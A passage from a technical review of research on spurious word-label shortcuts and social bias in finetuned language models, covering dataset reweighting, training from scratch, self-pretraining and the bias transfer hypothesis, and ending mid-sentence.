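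The QQP figures are also hard to interpret. The formula in the paper measures distance from an even split between the labels, but the caption to the results describes distance from the overall label shares. Wang and colleagues report that 63 per cent of QQP's pairs are non-duplicates, so a word with no connection to either label would still be 0.13 away from an even split. If the formula is right, much of the improvement on QQP may come from evening out the two labels across the whole dataset.

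The paper reports that the balance of the words used to test the models either improved, often dramatically, or stayed about the same in all three remaining datasets. On SNLI, 137 of these words appear in the test set, and only two clearly go against this pattern. The paper plots these results but gives no average, so it is unclear how much imbalance remained in the words that mattered most for the test.

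### Finetuning RoBERTa on the reweighted data

Serrano and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of RoBERTa, for 15 epochs (full passes over the training data), with three random seeds for each dataset and weighting. The reweighted runs used new seeds but otherwise the same settings. Validation accuracy changed by only about a point.

The table gives all their p-values from the permutation test, including those for the LSTMs discussed below.

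| Dataset | Weights | RoBERTa-large, three runs | LSTM from scratch, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Equal | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻²³, 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| SNLI | Adjusted | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | Equal | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| QNLI | Adjusted | 0.37, 0.76, 0.26 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | Equal | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶, 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ |
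| QQP | Adjusted | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

RoBERTa's p-values generally rose after reweighting, so the evidence of bias was weaker, though it was still very strong on SNLI and QQP. On SNLI and QNLI, every reweighted run had a higher p-value than every ordinary run. With three runs of each kind, this would happen by chance once in 20 times on a given dataset if reweighting had no effect. On QQP, one reweighted run had a lower p-value than one of the ordinary runs.

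P-values are a poor measure of how much the bias shrank, but they allow a rough estimate here because the test set is the same before and after rebalancing and RoBERTa's accuracy barely changed. The accuracy gap should therefore be roughly proportional to the z-score corresponding to the p-value under a normal curve. The average z-score falls from about 10.7 to 7.6 on SNLI and from about 9.4 to 6.0 on QQP, which suggests that the gap shrank by about 30 and 35 per cent respectively. These figures are approximate because some test examples belong to both groups, but most of the gap clearly survived.

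### LSTMs with no outside data

Pretraining was an obvious possible cause of the remaining bias. To test this, Serrano and colleagues trained six LSTMs from random weights, one for each combination of dataset and example weighting. Each LSTM had three layers and read the text in both directions. They also trained the word vectors on the task data alone, using continuous bag of words, which learns a vector for each word by predicting it from the words around it. Each example had the same weight in this step as it did in the LSTM's training.

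All six LSTMs showed strong evidence of bias, so pretraining is not necessary for a model to become biased in this way on these three datasets. The bias left in RoBERTa after reweighting is not, by itself, evidence that pretraining was the source, because an LSTM with no pretraining also stayed biased on the same reweighted data.

With reweighting, the LSTM p-values rose on SNLI and QNLI but fell on QQP, from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to about 10⁻⁷⁶². The paper's text describes them as rising, as RoBERTa's did, and doesn't mention the exception. On QQP, the LSTM may have become more biased, or it may have made more errors, which can also produce a smaller p-value. Reweighting towards an even split of labels could add errors on a test set with more non-duplicates than duplicates. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the LSTMs, and with only one run per condition the difference could also be due to chance.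 There is no sign that reweighting helped the LSTM on QQP.

The LSTMs also have far smaller p-values than RoBERTa, but they are probably weaker models, so the table cannot show that they are more biased on SNLI or QQP.

### Why QNLI looks different

On QNLI, the LSTM trained with equal weights had a p-value of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹, while the RoBERTa models had p-values between 0.0057 and 0.053. After reweighting, the LSTM was still clearly biased, but RoBERTa showed no evidence of bias. Serrano and colleagues infer that on QNLI "bias has entirely separate causes than training data", because only the models trained from scratch show significant evidence of bias.

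This inference is unsound. The LSTM was trained only on QNLI, so it must have learned there which words go with which label. The main alternative explanation is that unusual-label examples are harder or more often mislabelled, but that would also be a property of the data.

The effect of reweighting is also consistent with word correlations in the training data causing much of the bias. On QNLI, the LSTM's p-value rose by about 50 orders of magnitude, a much bigger change than on SNLI, and QNLI had the least imbalance left after reweighting. However, there was only one run for each weighting.

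A better interpretation is that the training data supplies the correlation and the learner determines whether it becomes a shortcut. RoBERTa and the LSTM had the same task data, but RoBERTa relied on the correlation much less, if at all. An LSTM trained from scratch has to learn both what words mean and how to match questions with answers from QNLI alone, and it may fall back on word cues when it fails. RoBERTa starts with most of that knowledge and may have little to gain from the cues. Serrano and colleagues come closer to this view when they say in their next sentence that factors in the reweighted data still contribute to bias.

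RoBERTa may also be biased on QNLI. With equal weights, two of its three p-values are below 0.05 and the third is just above it. The test could also miss a small bias in a model that makes few errors. Still, the QNLI result rules out pretraining as the main source of these shortcuts, since the evidence of bias is stronger for the model without pretraining.

### Imbalance that reweighting did not remove

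The most direct explanation for the surviving bias is that the reweighted data was still unbalanced. Serrano and colleagues conclude that models remain biased even when rebalancing removes "most lexical bias". That description fits QNLI and perhaps QQP, but about 70 per cent of the average imbalance in SNLI remained. Even QQP's imbalance after reweighting (0.047) was slightly higher than QNLI's before reweighting (0.042), and the LSTM trained on the original QNLI data was strongly biased.

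No one appears to have published a direct replication, but a small study of SNLI comes close to testing this explanation. For the ten words with the highest z-scores, Chen (2024), in *No More Distractions*, duplicated examples in which the word appeared with an unusual label until the labels for each word were nearly even. This increased the training set from 550,152 to 597,580 examples. Copying an example has much the same effect as raising its weight, but balancing ten words is far easier than balancing thousands.

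Chen finetuned ELECTRA-small on the original data and on the expanded data. The results cover nine of the words, and some of them are:

| Word | Usual-label accuracy, before → after | Unusual-label accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 98% → 97% | 85% → 89% |
| outdoors | 98% → 91% | 83% → 91% |
| friends | 96% → 96% | 71% → 75% |
| alone | 100% → 100% | 85% → 92% |
| asleep | 100% → 97% | 75% → 75% |

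The average gap across the nine words fell from about 13 points to about 9. The gap for "outdoors" disappeared, but nearly half of that change came from lower accuracy on usual-label examples. Overall accuracy rose from 89.1 to 89.7 per cent.

Balancing these words almost completely left about two thirds of the gap, which suggests that something besides leftover imbalance in single words keeps the bias going. The evidence is limited, because it comes from one run of each kind and some of the groups may contain only a few test examples. The method also counted the "cat" in "catch" as the word "cat", and the results omit "nobody", the most extreme case.

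### Correlations between word pairs and labels

Serrano and colleagues focus most on the possibility that models learned the same associations from pairs of adjacent words, or bigrams. They randomly picked 200 bigrams from each dataset and measured how far the bigrams' label shares were from the overall shares, before and after reweighting single words.

| Dataset | Bigram imbalance before | Bigram imbalance after |
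|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The imbalance of bigrams increased on all three datasets and doubled on SNLI. A model could therefore learn from bigrams the bias that reweighting had tried to remove from single words. In her doctoral dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) again attributes the surviving bias to the harmful effect of reweighting on more complex features. *CoBA* (2025) similarly warns that reweighting can create new biases by overemphasizing irrelevant features.

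The word "nobody" is an example of how this could happen. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, "nobody is" appears 1,784 times in SNLI and "nobody has" 340 times, always with contradiction. Reweighting can't balance these phrases because there are no counterexamples to weight up. If each phrase appears once per example, they account for 2,124 of the 2,368 contradictions with "nobody", leaving 244 contradictions and the 13 unusual examples.

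Suppose the weights balance the word "nobody" perfectly, with each contradiction counting about a third and each unusual example about 122. Outside the phrases "nobody is" and "nobody has", the 244 contradictions then have a total weight of about 82, and the 13 unusual examples have about 1,587. Contradiction's share of the weight there drops from 95 per cent to 5 per cent. A model can fit this data by answering "contradiction" for those two phrases and something else for "nobody" in other phrases. It would keep the shortcut in about nine out of ten cases and learn a new, equally bad rule for the rest.

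The bigram figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The sample includes only bigrams that occur at least once with every label, so it leaves out "nobody is" and every other bigram that reweighting cannot balance. Most distinct bigrams in a large dataset are rare, too. If a bigram appears in ten examples and one of them has a weight of 122, almost all of the bigram's weight goes to that example's label. This would raise the average imbalance without necessarily giving the model a useful rule.

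The paper also measured bigram correlations only in the data. Its abstract lists the worsened bigram bias among the findings about trained models, but it doesn't report a permutation test for bigrams. The bigram imbalance hardly changed on QQP, so the increase can't explain much there. The original bigram correlations could still be enough of an explanation, because a model can learn them even if they don't get worse.

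The next step would be to balance bigrams as well. Serrano and colleagues doubt that anyone can balance features of different sizes at the same time. They must be right for long enough phrases, because the longest phrase is the whole input, which normally has only one label, and weights cannot balance a phrase that occurs with only one label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues more generally that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much discards meaningful signal.

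### Too few good counterexamples

A higher weight makes an example count more but adds no new ones. After reweighting, 13 pairs supply two thirds of the training signal for "nobody", and a large model can memorise 13 pairs without learning anything general about the word. Serrano and colleagues suggest that models may generalise better to usual-label examples because they train on a wider variety of them. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) describes similar problems in work on images, where resampling can reduce the diversity of the training data and weighting the loss can make training unstable. A single "nobody" example that counts 122 times would dominate the update for any batch that contained it.

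Serrano and colleagues suspect that some unusual-label examples, such as those with "favorite", are of poor quality, and reweighting magnifies any errors they contain. If one of the 13 "nobody" pairs is actually a contradiction, its wrong label has as much influence as 122 ordinary examples. Changing the training data also can't remove the part of the accuracy gap that comes from label errors in the test set.

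One way to test the effect of variety is to add new examples instead of increasing the weight of old ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* did this with contrast pairs whose premises a language model had rewritten. The experiment took an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI and trained it further on 14,631 original examples containing common cue phrases, 14,631 rewritten versions, and, in each epoch, a fresh random sample of 29,262 ordinary SNLI examples.

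The model's consistency, the share of pairs for which it got both versions right, rose from 63.5 to 81.0 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by only one percentage point, to 88.4 per cent. A model with 90 per cent accuracy and independent errors would have a consistency of 81 per cent, so after this training the paired examples seem to have been no harder for the model than ordinary ones.

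This is a much bigger improvement than reweighting produced, which suggests that changing the data can work when the change includes new counterexamples. But the same procedure generated the training and test pairs, so the model may have learned something about how the language model rewrites premises. The new pairs also both broke the correlations of phrases such as "nobody is" and added variety, so the result doesn't show which of these changes helped. It does count against Serrano and colleagues' broadest conclusion, that altering existing training data distributions may not be able to reduce bias, although strictly that conclusion concerns existing data and these examples were new.

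### Weights that lose their effect

Importance weights can also lose their effect as training goes on. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough epochs, most of the weighted models were indistinguishable from models trained with equal weights.

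The loss function explains why. Let $m$ be the model's log-odds in favour of the correct label in a task with two labels. Once the model fits an example well, the loss on that example is close to $e^{-m}$. Giving the example a weight $w$ changes this to

$$w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount, $\ln w$, from the log-odds. For a weight of 364, this is about 5.9. A large network can make up that difference by becoming more confident about the example, and it can do this by memorising it. As training continues, the log-odds keep growing on all the examples, and a fixed handicap of 5.9 matters less and less.

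Theory explains this for linear models. If a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, ordinary training eventually approaches the boundary with the widest margin between them. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how they are weighted. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) studies the same setting and finds that the weights affect how fast the model converges.

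Byrd and Lipton tested whether this carries over to real networks, mainly with photographs of cats and dogs. They compared 17 weightings, taking a majority vote over nine runs of each. On average, 82 per cent of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as the 78 per cent agreement between runs with the same weighting but different random starts. They found a similar pattern when they finetuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. The more extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to lose their effect, whereas finetuning BERT usually takes three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats their experiments and reports consistent results.

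It is unclear how much the fading that Byrd and Lipton describe applies to Serrano and colleagues' models. Serrano and colleagues trained for 15 epochs, far fewer than 100, but SNLI has 549,367 examples and the paraphrase dataset has only a few thousand, so each epoch on SNLI involves many more updates. How well the model fits its training data matters more, but Serrano and colleagues don't report training accuracy. The weights still had some effect on RoBERTa at the end of finetuning, because the p-values changed. The weights had almost no effect on the SNLI LSTM, which would fit the fading. But the QNLI LSTM changed a great deal, so fading cannot be the full explanation for the LSTMs either.

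Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting by keeping the model from becoming ever more confident. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect where weighting did not, so it might also work better for word cues. For "nobody", however, it would mean keeping only six or seven of the 2,368 contradictions, so the model would hardly ever train on the word.

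### Limits of the LSTM control

Comparing the LSTMs with RoBERTa cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in architecture and size, and the LSTMs are probably much less accurate. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters, while the LSTMs have at most a few million outside their word vectors. Any of these differences could explain the QNLI result. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found that larger models rely less on the lexical overlap shortcut, and that longer training also leads models to stop using it. The paper traces the effect of size to the pretrained model, so size and pretraining may be difficult to separate even among transformers.

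The LSTMs' word vectors were trained to predict words in the task's own text, so the LSTMs had a small amount of self-pretraining before they learned any labels. This doesn't weaken the finding that outside text is unnecessary. But it means these LSTMs didn't start entirely from random weights, and the vectors may have made it easier for them to treat related cue words alike. Serrano and colleagues also trained the vectors on the weighted text, so reweighting the text changed the vectors too. An ordinary and a reweighted LSTM therefore differ in two parts of their training, while the RoBERTa models they compare differ in one.

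Training a transformer from random weights on the same task data would remove the difference in architecture, and giving it RoBERTa's design would also remove the difference in size.

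## Removing pretraining while keeping the transformer

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, trained a pretrained RoBERTa-base and a randomly initialized copy on the same task data and compared them. Both models have the same design and 125 million parameters, so only their starting weights differ, unlike the LSTMs and RoBERTa models of Serrano and colleagues.

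The experiment tested the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that social biases a language model acquires in pretraining persist in its behaviour after finetuning. Steed and colleagues call bias in the pretrained model upstream bias and bias in the finished classifier downstream bias. If the hypothesis is right, removing pretraining should change the downstream bias.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a transformer with random weights is already biased toward particular outputs, and that a weak trace of this bias remains after training on web text. The bias differs from one random seed to the next, so averaging over several seeds, as Steed and colleagues did with ten, should mostly cancel it.

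### Two tasks and their bias measures

The BIOS dataset has over 400,000 online biographies, and the task is to pick each person's occupation from a list of 28. Every biography originally used either he/him or she/her. Steed and colleagues used a version without the pronouns, so any bias has to come from other words, such as "mother". Let $\text{TPR}_{y,g}$ be the share of people with occupation $y$ and pronouns $g$ whose occupation the classifier gets right. The downstream bias for that occupation is

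$$\log \frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she/her}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he/him}}}$$

A value of zero means equal treatment. The classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one, which gives a value of about −0.26. The measure of upstream bias compares the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", after adjusting for how likely each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden.

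The WIKI dataset has nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which annotators labelled as toxic or not. A classifier may be biased by flagging a harmless comment as toxic because it contains one of 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "jewish". The downstream bias for a term is the logarithm of the ratio between the false positive rate on comments that mention it and the overall false positive rate. (The paper's formula describes toxic comments that the classifier misses, but the text and plots refer to false positives, so the notation is probably a mistake.) For upstream bias, the pretrained model fills in the blank in sentences such as "gay people are ___", and a second model rates how negative its suggestions are.

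The social bias that BIOS measures can be fully present in ordinary text. WIKI is closer to the "nobody" case because the task data itself contains a correlation between a word and a label. Some of the 50 terms appear in toxic comments much more often than others.

### How much of the bias survived

| | BIOS | WIKI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, pretrained | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, random start | 80.4% | 67.4% |
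| Correlation of upstream bias, random start and pretrained | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| Correlation of downstream bias, random start and pretrained | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The correlations compare the random models' biases with those of the pretrained model across the 28 occupations or the 50 terms. Before training on the task data, the two sets of biases were unrelated, as expected. After training, they were nearly the same on BIOS. The task data and the learner are therefore enough to produce almost the whole pattern of bias in occupation prediction.

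A correlation compares the pattern of biases, not their overall size, so it would still be 1 if every bias were half as large without pretraining. On WIKI, the typical bias moved slightly towards zero without pretraining, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

It is also unclear how high the correlation could go. Judging by the number of observations in the paper's regressions, the pretrained reference was a single finetuned model, and a second run from the same pretrained weights would not match it exactly. Small differences between these correlations probably mean little. When Steed and colleagues kept the pretrained weights but added uniform random noise to the word embeddings, the correlation on BIOS was 0.67, lower than with no pretraining.

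The accuracy gap on WIKI is a bigger problem, because the random-start models misclassified 32.6 per cent of comments and the pretrained model 5.7 per cent. Many of the extra errors are probably unrelated to the 50 terms. If so, they add noise to the false positive rates and lower the correlation, so 0.64 understates how much of the pattern a well-trained model would learn from the task data alone. But a poorly trained model might also rely more on single words, which would exaggerate some biases. The paper does not report what share of the comments is toxic, so readers cannot tell whether 67.4 per cent accuracy is better than labelling every comment harmless.

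The low accuracy may result from unsuitable training settings. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, trained RoBERTa-base from random weights on another set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. It reached an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.980 after pretraining on books and Wikipedia. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but the result suggests that this architecture can learn to detect toxicity quite well without pretraining. Steed and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on finetuning. They report three epochs in one place and five in another, with a learning rate that appears to be 5 × 10⁻⁶. Such small steps suit a pretrained model that needs little adjustment, but a model that starts from random weights must change much more.

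### Predicting downstream bias from its two possible sources

Steed and colleagues also used regression to ask whether downstream bias follows upstream bias or the imbalance in the task data. For BIOS they fitted

$$\log B_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 U_{m,y,s} + \beta_2 \pi_y + f_s + c_m$$

where $B_{m,y}$ is the ratio of true positive rates for model $m$ and occupation $y$, $U_{m,y,s}$ is the upstream bias measured with sentence template $s$, and $\pi_y$ is the share of she/her biographies in that occupation. The terms $f_s$ and $c_m$ absorb differences between templates and between models. If pretraining mattered most, $\beta_1$ should be clearly positive and larger than $\beta_2$.

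Across all the pretrained models, including those with added noise or other alterations, the effects were:

| Task | Change in the source | Associated change downstream |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Share of she/her biographies up 10 points | TPR ratio up 6.5% |
| BIOS | Upstream bias down 0.3 | TPR ratio up 0.5% |
| WIKI | Share of a term's mentions that are toxic up 10 points | False positive rate up 6.3% |
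| WIKI | Negative sentiment up 0.1 | False positive rate up 3.7% |

A debiasing method lowered upstream bias for nurses by about 0.3, and one standard deviation of the sentiment score is 0.1. On BIOS, the upstream effect is tiny and is in the opposite direction from the one the bias transfer hypothesis predicts.

Steed and colleagues conclude that imbalance in the task data explains most of the link between upstream and downstream bias. Their BIOS results for the unmodified pretrained model support this. Upstream bias alone explained 3 per cent of the variation in downstream bias, and adding the task-data imbalance raised this to 50 per cent. The upstream coefficient also changed sign, from 0.043 to −0.068. This is consistent with both biases reflecting the same habits in writing about occupations.

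The result is different on WIKI, where adding the imbalance raised the explained variation from 7 to 29 per cent but left the upstream coefficient almost unchanged, at 0.57. Imbalance in the task data predicts downstream bias there, but it doesn't account for the link with upstream bias, so pretraining seems to contribute separately.

The standard errors are probably too small. The BIOS regression for the unmodified model has 140 observations because it counts each of 28 occupations five times, once per template, with the same downstream value each time. For WIKI, the paper includes a check with one observation per term and a different measure of upstream bias. The coefficient on toxic mentions was still clearly above zero (0.62, with a standard error of 0.18), but the coefficient on upstream bias was not (0.29, with a standard error of 0.18).

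A regression also can't show that the imbalance causes the bias, and an experiment in the same paper suggests that pronoun counts alone don't cause it. Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation by removing biographies with the more common one, then finetuned the pretrained model again. Its biases barely changed, with a correlation of 0.94. They infer that the pronoun share is only a proxy for other differences between the biographies, such as the contexts in which words appear. Serrano and colleagues' reweighting had much the same problem. The BIOS results don't include a random-start model trained on balanced data, so they can't show whether pretraining helped the bias persist.

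### Removing either source, or both

For WIKI, the paper does include all four combinations. Steed and colleagues deleted every training comment that mentioned one of the 50 terms (they call this "scrubbing") and trained both kinds of model on the rest. The table shows how closely the downstream biases match those of the pretrained model finetuned on the full data.

| | Mentions kept | All mentions removed |
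|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained** | 1 (the reference) | 0.93 |
| **Random start** | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The random-start model trained without the mentions was never trained on the word "gay" or any of the other terms, so it could not learn a bias against particular terms. A correlation near zero was therefore almost guaranteed, and is mainly a check that the measurement works.

The 0.93 is more surprising because this model's finetuning data had no comments containing "gay", yet its biases were nearly the same as before. The model still had to learn what to label toxic from the finetuning data, which contained many toxic comments with other insults. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned during pretraining how people use the identity terms on the web, often as abuse. If "gay" is represented similarly to the remaining insults, a classifier that learns to flag those insults will flag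 "gay" too. Their model did classify the single word "gay" as toxic.

Given these results, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the bias is due to pretraining. Either source can sustain much of the bias when the other is missing, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still there. Suppose we treat the correlation as the amount of the original bias that is left. Removing pretraining first lowers it from 1 to 0.64, so pretraining seems to account for 0.36. Removing the mentions first lowers it only to 0.93, and removing pretraining then lowers it to 0.09, so pretraining seems to account for 0.84. The contribution of the mentions is likewise either 0.07 or 0.55, depending on the order. Correlations can't be added up like amounts, so the exact figures mean little, but any other measure would have the same problem.

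Once the mentions are removed, the difference between 0.93 and 0.09 comes entirely from pretraining. *From Global to Local* (2025), a paper on bias in image models, omits this result when it says Steed and colleagues found that finetuning data, not pretraining, strongly affects downstream bias. That is a fair description of the results with the mentions kept. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) similarly reports, in work on images, that biases from pretraining can persist even when the finetuning data does not contain them.

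Steed and colleagues also tried deleting only the toxic comments that mentioned the terms. This left "gay" only in harmless comments, but the correlation for the pretrained model was 0.99. For the random-start model it was −0.11, which is not reliably different from zero. The pretrained model's biases may still have shrunk, which a correlation would not show.

Partial cleaning of the training data is less effective. When Steed and colleagues left in even a small number of mentions, the randomly initialized model showed the same biases as the pretrained one. The paper's text does not give the number.

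The same test would be easy to run for "nobody" by deleting every SNLI training pair that contains the word and keeping those with "no one" and "never". An LSTM with no outside data would have no information about the word. A pretrained RoBERTa might well still answer "contradiction", because it already represents these words in similar ways.

### A replication with BERT

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated much of the experiment with BERT-base, using the same two datasets and five trials per condition. Downstream bias again changed little when they removed pretraining or added noise, and imbalance in the task data again predicted it better than upstream bias did. They present most of the results as plots, without correlations to compare with 0.93 and 0.64.

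The paper's abstract and body differ on whether changing the finetuning data affects a pretrained model's bias. The abstract reports that "even slight changes to co-occurrence rates" in that data have a significant effect. According to the findings listed in the introduction, such changes work only when the model is not pretrained, and the conclusion describes pretrained models as resistant to them. The results mostly support the body. Balancing the pronouns in BIOS had no effect on the pretrained model's bias, and scrubbing WIKI reduced bias only without pretraining.

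Baksi and colleagues ran one new experiment, which may be the one the abstract refers to. They deleted from the BIOS biographies the 75 words whose BERT representations were closest to those of "he" and "she". The pretrained model's bias then fell for every occupation, and the bias of the model without pretraining was almost zero. The pretrained model's change was not slight, and it shows that a pretrained model does respond when an edit removes the cues it was using. Pretraining may help a model find cues that the edit missed, which could explain the remaining difference between the two models. But a model that had learned little about occupations would also have little bias, so the comparison needs both models' accuracies as well.

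### The hypothesis in prompted models

More recently, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested the bias transfer hypothesis on prompted models in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. This measure had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the same measure taken when the model was only continuing a text, for all four models. They argue that the earlier findings against bias transfer apply to finetuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and don't extend to prompting.

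The difference is not surprising, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and adds no new classifier that must learn its labels from task data. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and they can't use the control with random weights because an untrained model can't answer a prompt. Their results also illustrate that you can learn little about the size of a bias from a correlation. For the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 percentage points with prompting, while the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same.

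### Keeping the pretraining exercise and dropping the outside text

Self-pretraining can show how much of the difference between a randomly initialized model and a pretrained one depends on outside text. Krishna and colleagues tried it on ten datasets. The table gives accuracies on three of them for ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters.

| Dataset | Random start | Self-pretrained | Pretrained on Wikipedia text of the same size | Standard pretrained model |
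|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.5% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| QQP | 82.9% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |
| PAWS | 50.0% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

On MNLI, self-pretraining gained 12.9 points over a random start, or 77 per cent of the 16.8 points gained by standard pretraining. The average over all ten datasets was 104 per cent, so self-pretraining did slightly better on average than standard pretraining, which used 10 to 500 times as much text. Krishna and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of pretraining comes from predicting words rather than from knowledge in the outside corpus. They don't claim that outside text is useless, and it clearly helped on MNLI.

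These results also show that a random-start model may fail to learn the task, in which case it can't be used to test whether the task data produces a shortcut. PAWS is a paraphrase dataset built by scrambling words, so many of its pairs contain the same words in a different order. The random-start model did no better than chance on it, and self-pretraining without any outside text raised accuracy to 97.5 per cent. With the larger RoBERTa-base, a random start gave 31.8 per cent on MNLI, about chance for three labels, and self-pretraining gave 75.1 per cent.

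*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) makes a similar case about comparisons between architectures. It uses Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. S4, in the last row of the table, is a state space model, a modern relative of recurrent networks.

| Model | From scratch | Self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, size used in earlier work | 53.7% | 81.3% |
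| Larger transformer | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

S4 was 12 points ahead of the larger transformer with training from scratch, but less than one point ahead after self-pretraining. Researchers had taken the original gap as evidence that transformers handle long inputs badly. Amos and colleagues argue that training from random weights leaves out the inductive bias that the pretraining objective provides, and so exaggerates the difference between the architectures. The gains from self-pretraining remained when both kinds of training had the same computing time, so extra computing time doesn't explain them.

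One of the six tasks is ListOps, in which a model must evaluate nested operations such as taking the maximum of a list of digits. The digits are random, so a model can rarely infer a hidden digit from its context. Self-pretraining still raised accuracy from 36 to 60 per cent, so it evidently did more than teach the model facts about its data.

In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) investigated why self-pretraining helps. They reproduced gains of 11 to 24 points on five of the tasks, then trained transformers from scratch with the attention weights frozen at their random starting values. Freezing the weights did not lower accuracy on four of the five tasks, and slightly raised it on one of those four, classifying small images. The attention layers had apparently learned almost nothing useful from ordinary training on labels.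 On the image task, copying only the attention weights, normalisation parameters and input embeddings from a self-pretrained model raised accuracy from about 50 to 71 per cent, nearly the full benefit of self-pretraining. Copying the feedforward layers instead of the attention weights gave no benefit.

If labels alone fail to train the attention layers, a transformer that starts from random weights may mostly add up evidence from separate words. It would then rely on cues such as "nobody" because it cannot compare the premise with the hypothesis. A shortcut in such a model would be weak evidence about what a pretrained model learns from the same data. The result on PAWS fits this explanation. However, Coser and colleagues used inputs far longer than an SNLI pair and did not test language inference.

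### Shortcuts in self-pretrained models

These studies of self-pretraining all measure accuracy. No one seems to have published a test of whether a self-pretrained text model learns the same word-label shortcuts as a standard pretrained one. Krishna and colleagues left toxicity and social bias to future work.

Self-pretrained and standard models make different mistakes. On QQP, their accuracies were almost equal, but on 8.9 per cent of examples one model was right and the other wrong. For two finetuned copies of the same pretrained model, the figure was about 5 per cent. The self-pretrained and standard models may rely on different cues, or they may have learned different things. Comparing their errors on usual-label and unusual-label examples would help to separate these explanations.

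The nearest experiment on shortcuts uses images. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) pretrained models without labels on the training images of five datasets that contain spurious correlations, then trained a linear classifier on the representations. Making the groups of examples equal in size did not improve performance on its own. Pretraining on the task's own data can therefore build a spurious feature into the representation before training on any labels. This could also happen with text. SNLI pairs thousands of captions with "Nobody is ...", and a model pretrained on its sentences might learn to treat these pairs as a distinct type.

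Self-pretraining could also weaken a shortcut. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) describes earlier work in which pretrained language models did better on data where a spurious correlation fails, because they generalised better from the few counterexamples in the training data. Self-pretrained models should share this advantage if practice at predicting words is enough to produce it, but not if it depends on a broad knowledge of language.

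Krishna and colleagues released their pretrained models, and their datasets include MNLI and QQP, so much of the material for a test already exists. Finetuning on MNLI and testing on HANS would show whether the overlap shortcut differs between a random start, self-pretraining and standard pretraining. It would be particularly useful to include a model pretrained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Its MNLI accuracy is almost identical to the self-pretrained model's, so better task performance could not explain a difference in the shortcut between the two.

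The test would need several pretraining runs of each kind. When Krishna and colleagues split QQP into random halves, models pretrained on one half scored about four points higher than models pretrained on the other, whichever half they were finetuned on. Two random halves of a large dataset should contain similar information, so chance in pretraining probably caused most of that difference.

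## Changing the pretraining while keeping the task data

Training a model from scratch shows what it can learn from the task data alone. The opposite experiment keeps the task data fixed and changes the pretraining. If two models finetuned on the same examples rely on different cues, and the difference is too large to be chance variation between runs, it must come from their pretraining. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues ran this experiment with image classifiers. They began with a linear model, where simple algebra shows which parts of the pretraining remain after finetuning.

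### Why finetuning leaves some weights alone

Suppose a model gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, and training reduces the squared error one example at a time. An example with target $y$ changes the weights by

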